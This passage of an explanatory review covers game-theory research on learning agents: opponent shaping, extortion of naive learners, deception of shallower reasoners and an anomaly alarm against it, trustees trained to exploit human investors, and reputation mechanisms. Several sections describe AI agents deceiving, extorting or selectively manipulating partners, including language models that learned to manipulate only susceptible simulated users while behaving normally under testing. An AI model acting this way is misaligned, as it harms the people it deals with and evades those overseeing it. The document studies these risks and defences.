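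With the correction, the agents learned to extort naive learners. They defected little in the early games, while the partner was learning to cooperate, then exploited the partner towards the end. When Meulemans and colleagues let two agents that had learned extortion play each other, both became cooperative. Learning-aware agents also cooperated with one another when their group included naive learners. Without naive learners, they remained stuck in mutual defection, because none of them could watch a partner learn and so discover that its own conduct affected how the partner behaved.

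Shaping doesn't always harm the partner. Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players collect apples that grow faster when someone cleans a river. Their agents got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning. The partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by less effective methods, because there were more apples to collect and the players spent less time attacking each other.

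The finding about mixed groups needs more support. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, their version learned to extort naive learners but did not produce cooperation in a mixed group. They had no code to work from, so the failure may come from an error in their reconstruction.

### Agents that work out whom they are playing

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without naive learners or any special mechanism for shaping. Their agents are small sequence models, neural networks that process the history of a game in order and output the next action. Each game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both players gain 1 point if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

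Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five probabilities are each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must work this out from the partner's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The second, *predictive policy improvement*, gives the agent an explicit opponent model. A network learns to predict how a game will continue, including both players' actions and the agent's rewards. Before each action, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds many times and is more likely to choose the action with the higher predicted total reward. It then retrains the network on the resulting games, and repeats the cycle 30 times. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

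To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the result in stages, first training an agent only against the random fixed strategies. Within a single game, the agent identified what kind of partner it had and switched to the best response to it. The network's internal settings stay the same during a game, and its behaviour changes only because the history it reads grows. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

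Defection is often the best response to a random strategy. With these payoffs, an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when its partner cooperates, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the partner at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time. A random strategy that reacted only to the agent's last action would have a one-in-eight chance of being that responsive.

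In the second stage, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent kept looking for the best response to what it had seen so far in the game, and the new agent learned to exploit this to get it to cooperate on unfair terms. With the predictive method, the new agent averaged about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point from steady mutual cooperation. With A2C, it averaged about 1.25. The A2C version may have found a better way to exploit its partner, or its partner may have been easier to exploit.

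When two extortioners played each other, both cooperated more as a game went on, because each could still adapt during the game and so each could push the other towards cooperation. With further training, they came to cooperate from early in the game. Agents trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

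When an agent trains against the full mix of partners, all of these steps happen together. The agent learns to adapt by playing against the random strategies, its adaptability makes it open to extortion, and learning agents that try to extort each other end up cooperating. Partway through training, the agents still tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later.

At the same stage, the agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with partners who retaliated, but they took advantage of many who did not, much as the well-informed buyer did in the earlier examples.

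### When the agents lose their reason to adapt

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part of the training at a time. In one version, they told each agent at the start of the game whom it was playing, giving it the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy but only a label for another learning agent. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents trained only against another learning agent. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

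The explanation fits both results. An agent has little reason to learn to read its partner's moves if it already knows whom it is facing or always faces the same kind of partner. If it doesn't adjust to its partner during a game, the partner has no learning to shape, so both agents learn to defect, as naive learners do.

In the first result, the label identified an agent's partner as another learner but didn't indicate how that learner would respond to cooperation or defection. An agent with a good model of those responses would have had a reason to cooperate, just as a LOLA agent does. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing more about a partner makes cooperation less likely in general.

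There are also reasons to be cautious about the main result. The games always lasted 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as close enough to endless for networks as small as theirs. A more capable agent might notice when the end was near, and the reasoning that undermines cooperation in games of known length could then apply. Meulemans and João Sacramento worked on both this study and the earlier one on mixed groups, so the two are not independent.

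### A language model that exploits its partner

Garcia Segura and colleagues got a much less friendly result when they replaced one of their two naive learners with a shaper. The remaining naive learner saw only the result of the previous round and updated its strategy after every 20-round game. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each result had occurred, and it updated only after five games, based on its total reward. It could therefore learn how its actions in one game affected its partner's behaviour in the next.

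After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. The partner kept cooperating even though the shaper almost always defected. By defecting too, it would have earned about 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection. Extortion of the kind Press and Dyson described never leaves a partner who responds well worse off than mutual defection, because it gives the partner a small reward for cooperating.

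The course of training suggests how this happened. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady while its partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation further, a little at a time. By then the partner hardly ever defected, so it probably had few chances to learn that defecting would earn more. The method worked about equally well on partners that began by cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though the shaper had to cooperate for longer at first with the less cooperative ones. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come only from having more information.

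The same technique produced cooperation when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome, while leaving its partner's payoffs unchanged. Every pair then reached mutual cooperation, and the partner earned 2.86 points a round instead of the 1 point it earned without a shaper. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points worked less well, because it gave the shaper an incentive to cooperate even with a defector, which gave its partner an incentive to defect.

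These experiments used one small model from 2024, which chose between two actions and could not send messages. Larger models might be better at shaping others, but they might also be harder to exploit.

### An update rule that exploits learners and cooperates with itself

Lee and colleagues went further and had a program discover how to learn. Their method, DUOS, starts each relationship with a random strategy and plays matches of 20 rounds. After each match, a network uses the agent's own record to adjust the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation. The network is never given the partner's strategy, payoffs or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained it to earn as much as possible over 100 matches, against copies of itself, naive learners and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They then added opponents they had trained to exploit it.

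In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the relationships with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time, and can't be explained by DUOS's final strategy alone.

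Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. This is weaker evidence about selfish agents than it seems, because in training each copy received the average of the two players' scores, which gave it a direct incentive to cooperate with the other.

Lee and colleagues also held a tournament between several shaping methods, including a version of LOLA that estimates its partner's strategy from that partner's actions, and SHAPER, a simpler successor to M-FOS. Mutual cooperation would have earned each player 3 points a round.

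| Pairing | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA and DUOS | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| M-FOS and DUOS | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |

Two agents that can shape each other do not necessarily cooperate. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, and when they played each other, each earned less than half of what mutual cooperation would have given it. Lee and colleagues tested another version of M-FOS whose training shifted gradually from naive learners to learners of its own kind, and it cooperated with the latter almost from the first match. Training against partners that can also shape seems to matter as much as the ability to shape.

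DUOS had the highest average score in the tournament even though it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. Tit-for-tat similarly earned a high total score in Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring each partner.

### From learning programs to people

None of these experiments involved people, so any conclusion about a wholesaler is an inference. The cooperative results depend on both sides shaping each other, but a developer might train a purchasing agent against simulated customers and suppliers, then deploy it without further training. The wholesaler would then be adapting from week to week to an agent that had already learned how adaptable partners behave, much like the frozen agent's position in Weis and colleagues' second stage. In the closest test, Meulemans and colleagues fixed a LOLA agent's strategy and had it play a new learner, which gave in.

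But people don't behave much like naive learners. A naive learner does whatever raises its own score, while Hilbe and colleagues' participants gave up money rather than cooperate fully with an extortionate program. A wholesaler can also push back by sending stale goods after every short payment and fresh goods after every full one. An agent that adapts to the history of their dealings, as the sequence models do, could learn from this that paying in full earns more, even though its training has ended. Resistance can fade, however. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants who knew they were playing a program gave in more and more over 500 rounds.

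Shaping also takes time. DUOS played its naive learners for 1,000 rounds, which would take 19 years at one order a week. A game in Weis and colleagues' experiment would take almost two years, but the average relationship in the weekly order lasts five weeks. An agent that had learned from thousands of earlier suppliers could start with a good idea of what works. But a person may need much less evidence than these programs, and could realize from a single invented complaint that the agent is cheating.

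An agent's strategy would depend on the partners it trained with. Weis and colleagues' random strategies seldom retaliated firmly enough to make cooperation more rewarding than defection. In most of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed, people mainly used tit-for-tat, grim trigger or constant defection. If an agent trained with people like these, and the relationships were likely to last, cooperation would already be its best response to many of them. It might learn to cooperate with them without learning to extort. If it trained with people as forgiving as some of those who chatted with GPT-5.2 seemed to be, it would have more chances to exploit them.

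People can also leave, whereas the partners in all these experiments had to keep playing however badly the other side treated them. A wholesaler who could earn the equivalent of 17 points a week from another customer would have no reason to accept less from the agent for long after noticing the difference. The agent therefore couldn't keep leaving a partner with less than mutual defection would, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper did. It could still use milder extortion, which gives a cooperating partner slightly more than mutual defection would.

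## Players who model others more deeply than they are modelled

A naive learner is easy to shape, but even a player that models its partner can lose out if the partner takes that modelling into account. Suppose the wholesaler studies the agent's payments to work out what kind of customer it is. An agent that knows this can choose its payments to influence what the wholesaler concludes.

### Levels of modelling

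A player's depth of mentalising is the number of such steps it can handle. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), every player assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it. The simplest player, at level −1, reacts to the latest action and doesn't model anyone.

A level-0 player assumes that its partner is one of these reactive players. It assigns a probability to each type the partner might be and updates these probabilities after every action, as the purchasing agent did with a new wholesaler. It uses them to predict what the partner will do next.

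A level-1 player assumes that its partner is at level 0, so it models the partner's beliefs as well as its aims. It can calculate how each of its own actions would change those beliefs, and what the partner would then do. For an agent A and a wholesaler W, the effect is a product of two terms:

∂p_W/∂φ_A = (∂p_W/∂b_W) · (∂b_W/∂φ_A)

Here φ_A is the agent's strategy, b_W is the wholesaler's belief about the agent, and p_W is the chance that the wholesaler sends fresh goods next week. The last term measures how much the agent's strategy changes the wholesaler's belief, and the term before it measures how much that belief changes what the wholesaler does. LOLA's shaping term has a similar form, but it works through what the partner learns to do rather than what the partner believes about the agent.

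A level-0 wholesaler can't infer that the agent is manipulating it, because none of the customer types it considers thinks about the wholesaler's beliefs. Alon and colleagues argue that no player can make generally correct inferences about a player with a deeper model, because the shallower player would have to model someone who is modelling it, which leads to the paradoxes of self-reference. This limit applies to players with a fixed level. A real wholesaler can suspect a con without working out how it works, and Alon and colleagues base their defence on this.

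### Deceiving a shallower player

Alon and colleagues simulated 12 rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing.

The level-0 receiver thinks the sender either makes offers at random or is self-interested. A self-interested sender opens with an offer close to zero and raises it after a rejection, so the receiver gains by rejecting early offers. Rejecting a random sender's offer has no effect on the next one, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

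The level-1 sender therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested sender would hardly ever make, then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver still believes the sender is random, because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, so any run of low offers is as likely as any other run. In the simulations, the deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender insisted on keeping.

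A purchasing agent could do something similar by making its short payments look like the errors of a disorganised accounts department. If the wholesaler retaliates only to change a customer's behaviour, it has no reason to retaliate against errors it believes are random. So an agent that can influence the wholesaler's beliefs could profit from defecting even against a conditional cooperator. An agent that only predicts actions can profit this way only from partners who forgive defections whatever the reason for them.

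### An alarm for behaviour that fits no model

Alon and colleagues call the defence ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). It lets the receiver notice that something is wrong without understanding what. The receiver runs two tests on every type on its list.

In one test, the receiver checks whether the sender's actions look typical of that type. It simulates many games against that type and compresses each record of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. A record full of repeated offers compresses much further than a random one. If the real record compresses unusually well or badly compared with the simulated ones, the type fails. In the other test, the receiver compares its total earnings with its earnings in simulated games against that type. If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

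If no type is left, the receiver concludes that it is facing a player it can't model. It stops relying on its beliefs and switches to grim trigger, rejecting every offer from then on. This costs the receiver money too, but the threat can deter a deeper player because that player can simulate the receiver, including its alarm, and foresee how much it would lose by cheating.

The alarm made the outcome more equal, but the sender still pretended to be random. It now had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total earnings close to what a random sender would have provided. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender kept pretending for as long as it profited, then set off the alarm and ended the dealings.

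A fairer split didn't always leave the receiver better off. Some alarm settings cut its earnings against a deceptive sender by more than half compared with no alarm. Strict settings also made the receiver mistake truly random senders for deceivers and reject all their offers. No single setting worked best against every kind of sender.

A wholesaler could build a similar alarm from its ledger. Suppose honest customers underpay by mistake one week in ten, and the wholesaler stops deliveries to anyone with five or more short payments after 20 weeks. It would wrongly drop about 4% of its honest customers. A cheating agent that knew the limit could underpay four times and gain 28 extra points, compared with 140 for underpaying every week if there were no alarm. Raising the limit to six short payments would reduce the share of honest customers dropped to about 1%, but would let the agent underpay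 a fifth time.

### Bluffing in a zero-sum game

Alon and colleagues also tested the alarm in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The computer picks one of two payoff tables at random and uses it for all 12 rounds. One player chooses rows and may know which table is in use, while the other chooses columns and never knows. The players don't see their points until the end. The row player's points are:

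| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1, top row** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Table 1, bottom row** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Table 2, top row** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Table 2, bottom row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 is in use and the row player knows it. A level −1 row player assumes its partner picks columns at random, so it prefers the top row, which averages 2 points, compared with 0.67 for the bottom row. A level-0 column player sees the top row, infers that table 1 is in use and picks the middle column, where it loses nothing.

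A level-1 row player opens with the bottom row instead, so the column player infers that table 2 is in use, picks the left column and loses 4 points. The row player's lead averaged 7 points a round, out of a possible 8. But a level-2 column player expects this bluff, so it picks the right column and takes 2 points from the row player. The row player attributes the unexpected choice to chance and keeps bluffing.

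When Alon and colleagues gave the level-1 row player the alarm, it noticed that the column player's choices were unusual and switched to the row whose worst result was better. This is the top row in table 1, the one an honest player would choose. The level-2 player's best reply is the middle column, so both ended up with nothing. The row player was 2 points a round better off with the alarm, but could no longer win by bluffing.

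All this evidence comes from simulations in which the deeper player knew exactly how its partner reasoned and how its partner's alarm worked. An agent is unlikely to know a wholesaler that well. The wholesaler's alarm could also go off because its picture of ordinary customers is wrong. Alon and colleagues compare such false alarms to paranoia. Their alarm can go off even when a partner is more generous than expected, although they note that one could tune it to react only to losses.

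### A trustee trained on a model of people

An agent can also learn from data how people respond, without explicitly representing their beliefs. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with the trust task, a longer version of the trust game in which people exploited machines. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and decides how many to give a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much of it to return.

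First, 232 people invested with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. Dezfouli and colleagues used records of these games to train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of play, to predict each person's next investment. The network had only three internal cells, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

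Dezfouli and colleagues then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train trustees against it. Each trustee received the network's running summary as input, so it could learn how its repayments affected later investments. When a trained trustee played a real person, the network processed that person's choices and supplied the same kind of summary.

One trustee's objective was to earn as much as possible. It began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it sent back as much as 75% to encourage them to invest more. Playing 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* that it earned 273 units. A trustee could earn at most 600, if the investor handed over everything and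 got nothing back.

The other trustee's objective was to earn the same as the investor. For example, if a person invested 10 units, the trustee received 30 and could send back a third, leaving each with 20 for that round. A person who invested fewer than 5 units would be ahead even if the trustee sent nothing back, so this trustee also made high repayments early on to encourage hesitant investors. The 155 people who played with it invested more as the game went on, and the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random or the self-interested trustee.

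Both trustees learned from the same model of people and differed only in their objectives. At first they treated hesitant investors similarly, so an investor who got a generous early repayment could not easily tell which trustee had sent it.

The result has limits. Both trustees did slightly worse with real people than with simulated ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they drew the participants from different pools. They also warn that a trained trustee can steer a game into situations that never came up with the random trustee, where the network's predictions may be poor. Each unit was worth one cent, so people had little reason to guard against exploitation.

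How much an agent gains also depends on what kind of model it has. In another of their experiments, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a program tried to steer them towards one by deciding when each would give a reward. The program had to assign 25 rewards to each square, but people still chose the target 70% of the time. Simulated people chose the target 76% of the time when the program had been trained on human data, but only 58% when it had been trained on a standard learning algorithm, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

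### Who is easy to steer

Zhang and colleagues repeated the trust experiment with language models as investors, training new trustees for each model. The self-interested trustee earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, more than it did from people. It earned 205 against Gemini 1.5, which earned 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the trustee had to keep making occasional high repayments, and it finished with less than they did.

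Those two models were also too cautious with a trustee that wanted equal earnings. They reduced their investments even when it made moderate repayments, so both sides earned little. Yet they could still be steered in a version of the two-square task, where Zhang and colleagues raised how often GPT-4 chose the target from 57% to 93%, and how often DeepSeek-V3 did from 62% to 95%. All four models are now old, so these figures may not describe newer ones, but they suggest that a partner can resist one kind of manipulation and still be vulnerable to another.

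An agent might also predict which people it can steer before it tries. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to records of people making choices like those in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments. In the two-option task, the manipulating program changed how people responded when a choice went unrewarded, but not when it was rewarded. The network's representation of a person's earlier behaviour predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people. George and colleagues want to use such measurements to detect manipulation early, but an agent could use them to choose its targets. The experiments did not involve a partner who could retaliate, so they don't show whether the same measure would identify a forgiving wholesaler.

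Training can teach a language model to choose whom to manipulate, even if nobody builds a separate model of people. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. The purchasing agent that cheats only unconditional cooperators is selective in the same way.

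Such selective behaviour is hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who samples 50 at random has a 36% chance of meeting none of them. Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and filtering out bad answers with other language models. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. But the users were simulated, and a real person's susceptibility may be much harder to detect from a conversation.

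### When both sides model each other

In all these cases, one side predicts the other better than the other predicts it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the case where both sides learn. They proved in 1993 that if each player's initial beliefs give some weight to the other's actual strategy, and each plays a best response to its beliefs, both will eventually predict the course of play accurately. Their behaviour then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

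The equilibrium need not be cooperative, even when both players predict each other correctly. Suppose the agent and the wholesaler each believe that the other plays either grim trigger or always defect, and the continuation probability is 0.8. Each should then cooperate if it gives grim trigger a probability of at least 27%. If both start at 50%, both cooperate in the first week, learn that the other plays grim trigger, and go on cooperating for an expected 150 points each. If both start at 20%, both defect in the first week, see the defection they expected, and end up with 85 each.

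John Nachbar showed in 1997 that Kalai and Lehrer's condition can be hard to meet. In the penalty example, the goalkeeper and the taker each have a list of rules that the other might be following. If the goalkeeper predicts a shot to the left, he dives left. If the taker has predicted that dive, she shoots right, and the goalkeeper's prediction was wrong. They can't both predict correctly and both respond optimally, so at least one must be following a rule that isn't on the other's list. They could avoid the problem by choosing at random, but a player who is confident of what the other will do has no reason to do so.

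Nachbar proved a general version of this conflict. In many repeated games, if players' beliefs let them learn to predict a sufficiently wide and even-handed range of strategies, their own best responses fall outside that range. The prisoner's dilemma can be easier, as it was in the grim trigger example, but each player there began with a short list that happened to include the other's strategy. An agent might start with such a list when dealing with a copy of itself, but it has less reason to expect its list to cover everything a wholesaler might do.

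Computing power alone doesn't remove the difficulty. In 1996, Nachbar and William Zame proved that in games including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a computer program can follow have no best response that any program can follow.

### Programs that can read each other

Players would not need to infer each other's strategies if they could read them. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies single-round games between programs that see each other's source code before they act. The simplest way to get cooperation is with a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but then even a trivial difference in the code leads to defection.

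Critch and colleagues instead consider pairs of programs that each try to prove what the other will do, searching through every possible proof up to a set length. A program may be called *trusting* if it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, and *wary* if it defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. If the programs can search through long enough proofs, two trusting programs defect against each other and two wary programs cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two wary programs would do, around 95% guessed wrong.

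The result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. For two wary programs, the argument starts from the self-referential sentence "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will both cooperate." If they verify it, they can also verify that they have done so, and therefore that both will cooperate. A wary program that has verified that both will cooperate does cooperate, so the sentence is true. This argument proves the sentence, and the programs can find it, so they cooperate. For two trusting programs, the same argument proves that they will defect, because a proof of defection is what makes them defect.

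Reading the other player's code can change the best choice in a single weekly order. Defection no longer dominates, because whether a wary program cooperates depends on what the agent will do. An agent whose code provably cooperates gets 30 points, while one that defects gets 17. A wary program also can't lose to a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that its partner will too.

However, readable code doesn't protect an unconditional cooperator. An agent that wants only points could see from the code that its partner will never retaliate, and take 37 points without first losing points on a test. A wary program would cooperate in this case, but only because its designer gave it a rule that makes it give up the 7 extra points.

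Critch and colleagues show that programs can still cooperate when their choices are partly random. If wary programs accept a proof that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 95%, and then do the same themselves, both cooperate at least 90% of the time. They also describe a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. It cooperates with copies of itself and with wary programs. But searching every possible proof takes far too long to be practical. When they wrote the paper, it was still an open problem whether two wary programs with a more efficient search could reach cooperation on an ordinary computer.

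A wholesaler has no source code to show, and proving how a large neural network will behave is much harder than proving how a program of a few lines will. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might achieve something similar by inspecting each other's policies, staff and records. Between an agent and a person, it is more likely that only one can read the other. A wholesaler that could run a copy of the agent would have the better model, because it could test late or stale deliveries on the copy and see which ones the agent would let pass.

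## Reputation, punishment and unequal power

A wholesaler that can't run a copy of the agent can still ask other wholesalers how the agent has treated them. If they share what they know, the agent may lose business by cheating a wholesaler, even one that never retaliates.

### What other partners need to know

Against an unconditional cooperator, an agent that defects every week can expect to earn 35 points more than one that always pays in full. Suppose the agent also buys from other wholesalers, who all play grim trigger and would stop cooperating as soon as they heard about the cheating. The agent would then earn 17 points a week from each of them instead of 30, an expected total loss of 52 points per wholesaler. With one other wholesaler, the agent loses by cheating if the chance that the news gets out is above 67%. With five, it loses if the chance is above about 13%.

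Game theorists call this *indirect reciprocity*, in which players treat a partner according to how that partner has treated others. It works only if the news reaches the other wholesalers, they can tell which customer it concerns, and they have a reason to act on it.

Wholesalers who hear that the agent has cheated someone else may have no reason to react if the agent models its partners well. Such an agent cheats only wholesalers who never retaliate, so a wholesaler who plays grim trigger would be safe with it. That wholesaler would give up 13 points a week by refusing to cooperate, just to punish the agent for cheating somebody else. Wholesalers would still have a reason to react if they took the news as a sign that the agent cheats everyone, or if they feared that it would misjudge them.

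### Genuine and invented complaints

Other wholesalers also need to know why the agent underpaid. Suppose a wholesaler sends stale goods and the agent underpays the next week, as tit-for-tat requires. If other wholesalers see only the short payment, they will treat the agent as a cheat. The agent might then do better to accept stale goods, and wholesalers could cheat it without being punished. But if other wholesalers excuse every short payment that comes with a complaint, the agent can invent complaints.

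A rule called *standing*, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, deals with this problem. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, everyone starts in good standing, and a player loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. The agent can therefore underpay a wholesaler in bad standing without losing its good standing. But to apply the rule, a new wholesaler has to know whether the earlier one deserved the short payment. That depends on how the earlier wholesaler had treated its other customers, whether they had deserved it, and so on back to the beginning.

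Tewolde and colleagues prove that if players can see this full record, and another round is likely enough, they can all cooperate in an equilibrium where each would want to carry out its threats. If players see only a partner's own past actions, the result is weaker, because the equilibrium may rest on threats that players would rather not carry out. Tewolde and colleagues also cite evidence that people mostly judge one another by this simpler record.

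### Starting again under a new name

A bad record matters only as long as the agent has to keep it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied settings where people can easily change their names, as they often can on the internet. They found that substantial cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with established reputations.

Suppose wholesalers send every new customer stale goods in the first week, and fresh goods from then on if the customer paid in full. An established agent that cheats and then changes its name gains 7 points. But there is an 80% chance of another week, in which it would be treated as a new customer and earn nothing instead of 30 points. Its expected loss of 24 points exceeds its gain, so it has no reason to cheat. However, honest newcomers also get stale goods in their first week, which lowers their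 expected total from 150 points to 120. The two sides together earn 37 points that week instead of 60.

Dues of about 9 points would be enough to make changing names unprofitable here, but they can't fall to zero. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players can freely change names and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. They also discuss charging for a new name. A fee of 9 points would deter the agent without anyone sending stale goods, but it would keep out a shop that expected to gain less than 9 points from trading. They also propose giving each person one free name that they can't replace.

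Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, find that "whitewashing", or dropping a bad name to escape punishment, makes cooperation less stable. A name can still deter cheating even if nobody knows who is behind it. In *Credit and Anonymity*, Schneider and Taudien (2024) show that lenders can lend to anonymous borrowers, partly because a borrower who defaults loses the reputation built up under a pseudonym. An agent with a long record of prompt payment would have the same reason to protect its name.

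### Many copies of one model

If a purchasing agent underpays a wholesaler, the wholesaler might blame the shop the agent buys for, that particular agent, the model it runs on, or the company that developed the model. How much the agent loses by underpaying depends on which of these the wholesaler blames.

If wholesalers blame the model, one exposed defection can hurt every shop that uses it. Suppose 1,000 copies each buy from a different wholesaler. The first copy's wholesaler always cooperates, but the other 999 would stop cooperating for good if they heard that any copy had cheated. The first copy gains an expected 35 points by cheating every week, but if the news gets out, the other copies lose a total of about 52,000. If the first copy gave all copies' points equal weight, it would cheat only if the chance of exposure was below about one in 1,500. It would cheat whatever the chance if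 it cared only about its own points, because its own wholesaler never retaliates.

A developer can have a stronger reason to prevent cheating than any single copy of its AI agent does. If one copy would cheat a patient wholesaler, the others probably would too in the same situation, so the developer could be exposed many times over, and it loses customers whichever copy gets caught.

If wholesalers blame only the agent, the shop can replace or rename it and start again with a clean record, even if the new agent runs on the same model. Wholesalers could protect themselves by keeping the record in the shop's name, since a shop can't change its address and bank account as easily as it can replace an agent. This would be harder with an agent that traded online without a known owner. *Infrastructure for AI agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that would link an agent's actions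 to the agent and to the person or company behind it. Even with a reliable link, a new version of a model may behave better or worse than its record suggests.

### Language models with changing partners

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate when they keep meeting new partners but can see each partner's record. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told all six to maximise their own points.

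The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, each of three players decides whether to pay into a common fund, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

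Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game. With *repetition*, players kept the same partners, and with *reputation*, they changed partners every round but saw the new partner's record. In both cases, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and players could see the last three rounds.

With *mediation*, players could let a third party choose for them according to a rule it announced in advance. In the weekly order, the mediator might cooperate for both sides if both delegate, but defect for a side that delegates alone. If the wholesaler delegates, the agent gets 30 points by also delegating and at most 17 by refusing.

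With *contracts*, players could agree on payments that depended on what each did. Suppose the agent and the wholesaler agree that anyone who defects against a cooperating partner must pay that partner 18 points. The defector then keeps 19 points instead of 37, and the partner gets 18 instead of nothing. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whatever the other side does. In the experiment, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to that game.

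The table gives the average results for all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened in a simulated population where the models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own actions only | 0.32 | – |
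| Reputation, with context | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation were best at producing cooperation, which fell sharply when partners changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection paid 1 point and mutual cooperation 2, models averaged 1.77 points with the same partner and about 1.4 with changing partners. A visible record helped most in the trust game but didn't help at all in the traveller's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the selection test on reputation, so the finding that selection increases cooperation doesn't cover reputation.

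In theory, players need to know the context of a past defection, but these models did slightly worse with that information. They also cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, possibly because language models handle long histories poorly. When players saw only a partner's own actions in the prisoner's dilemma, lowering the probability of another round from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the average payoff from 1.32 to 1.54. This is harder to explain, because the change should have weakened the reason to cooperate.

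With changing partners, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. A model that defected to punish a cheat would therefore probably face defection itself. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative players might be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This difference may simply reflect a decline in cooperation after the first round, because all players started at the same time and only first-round partners had no record. It therefore doesn't show that the models favour newcomers over partners with good records, which would reward an agent for changing its name.

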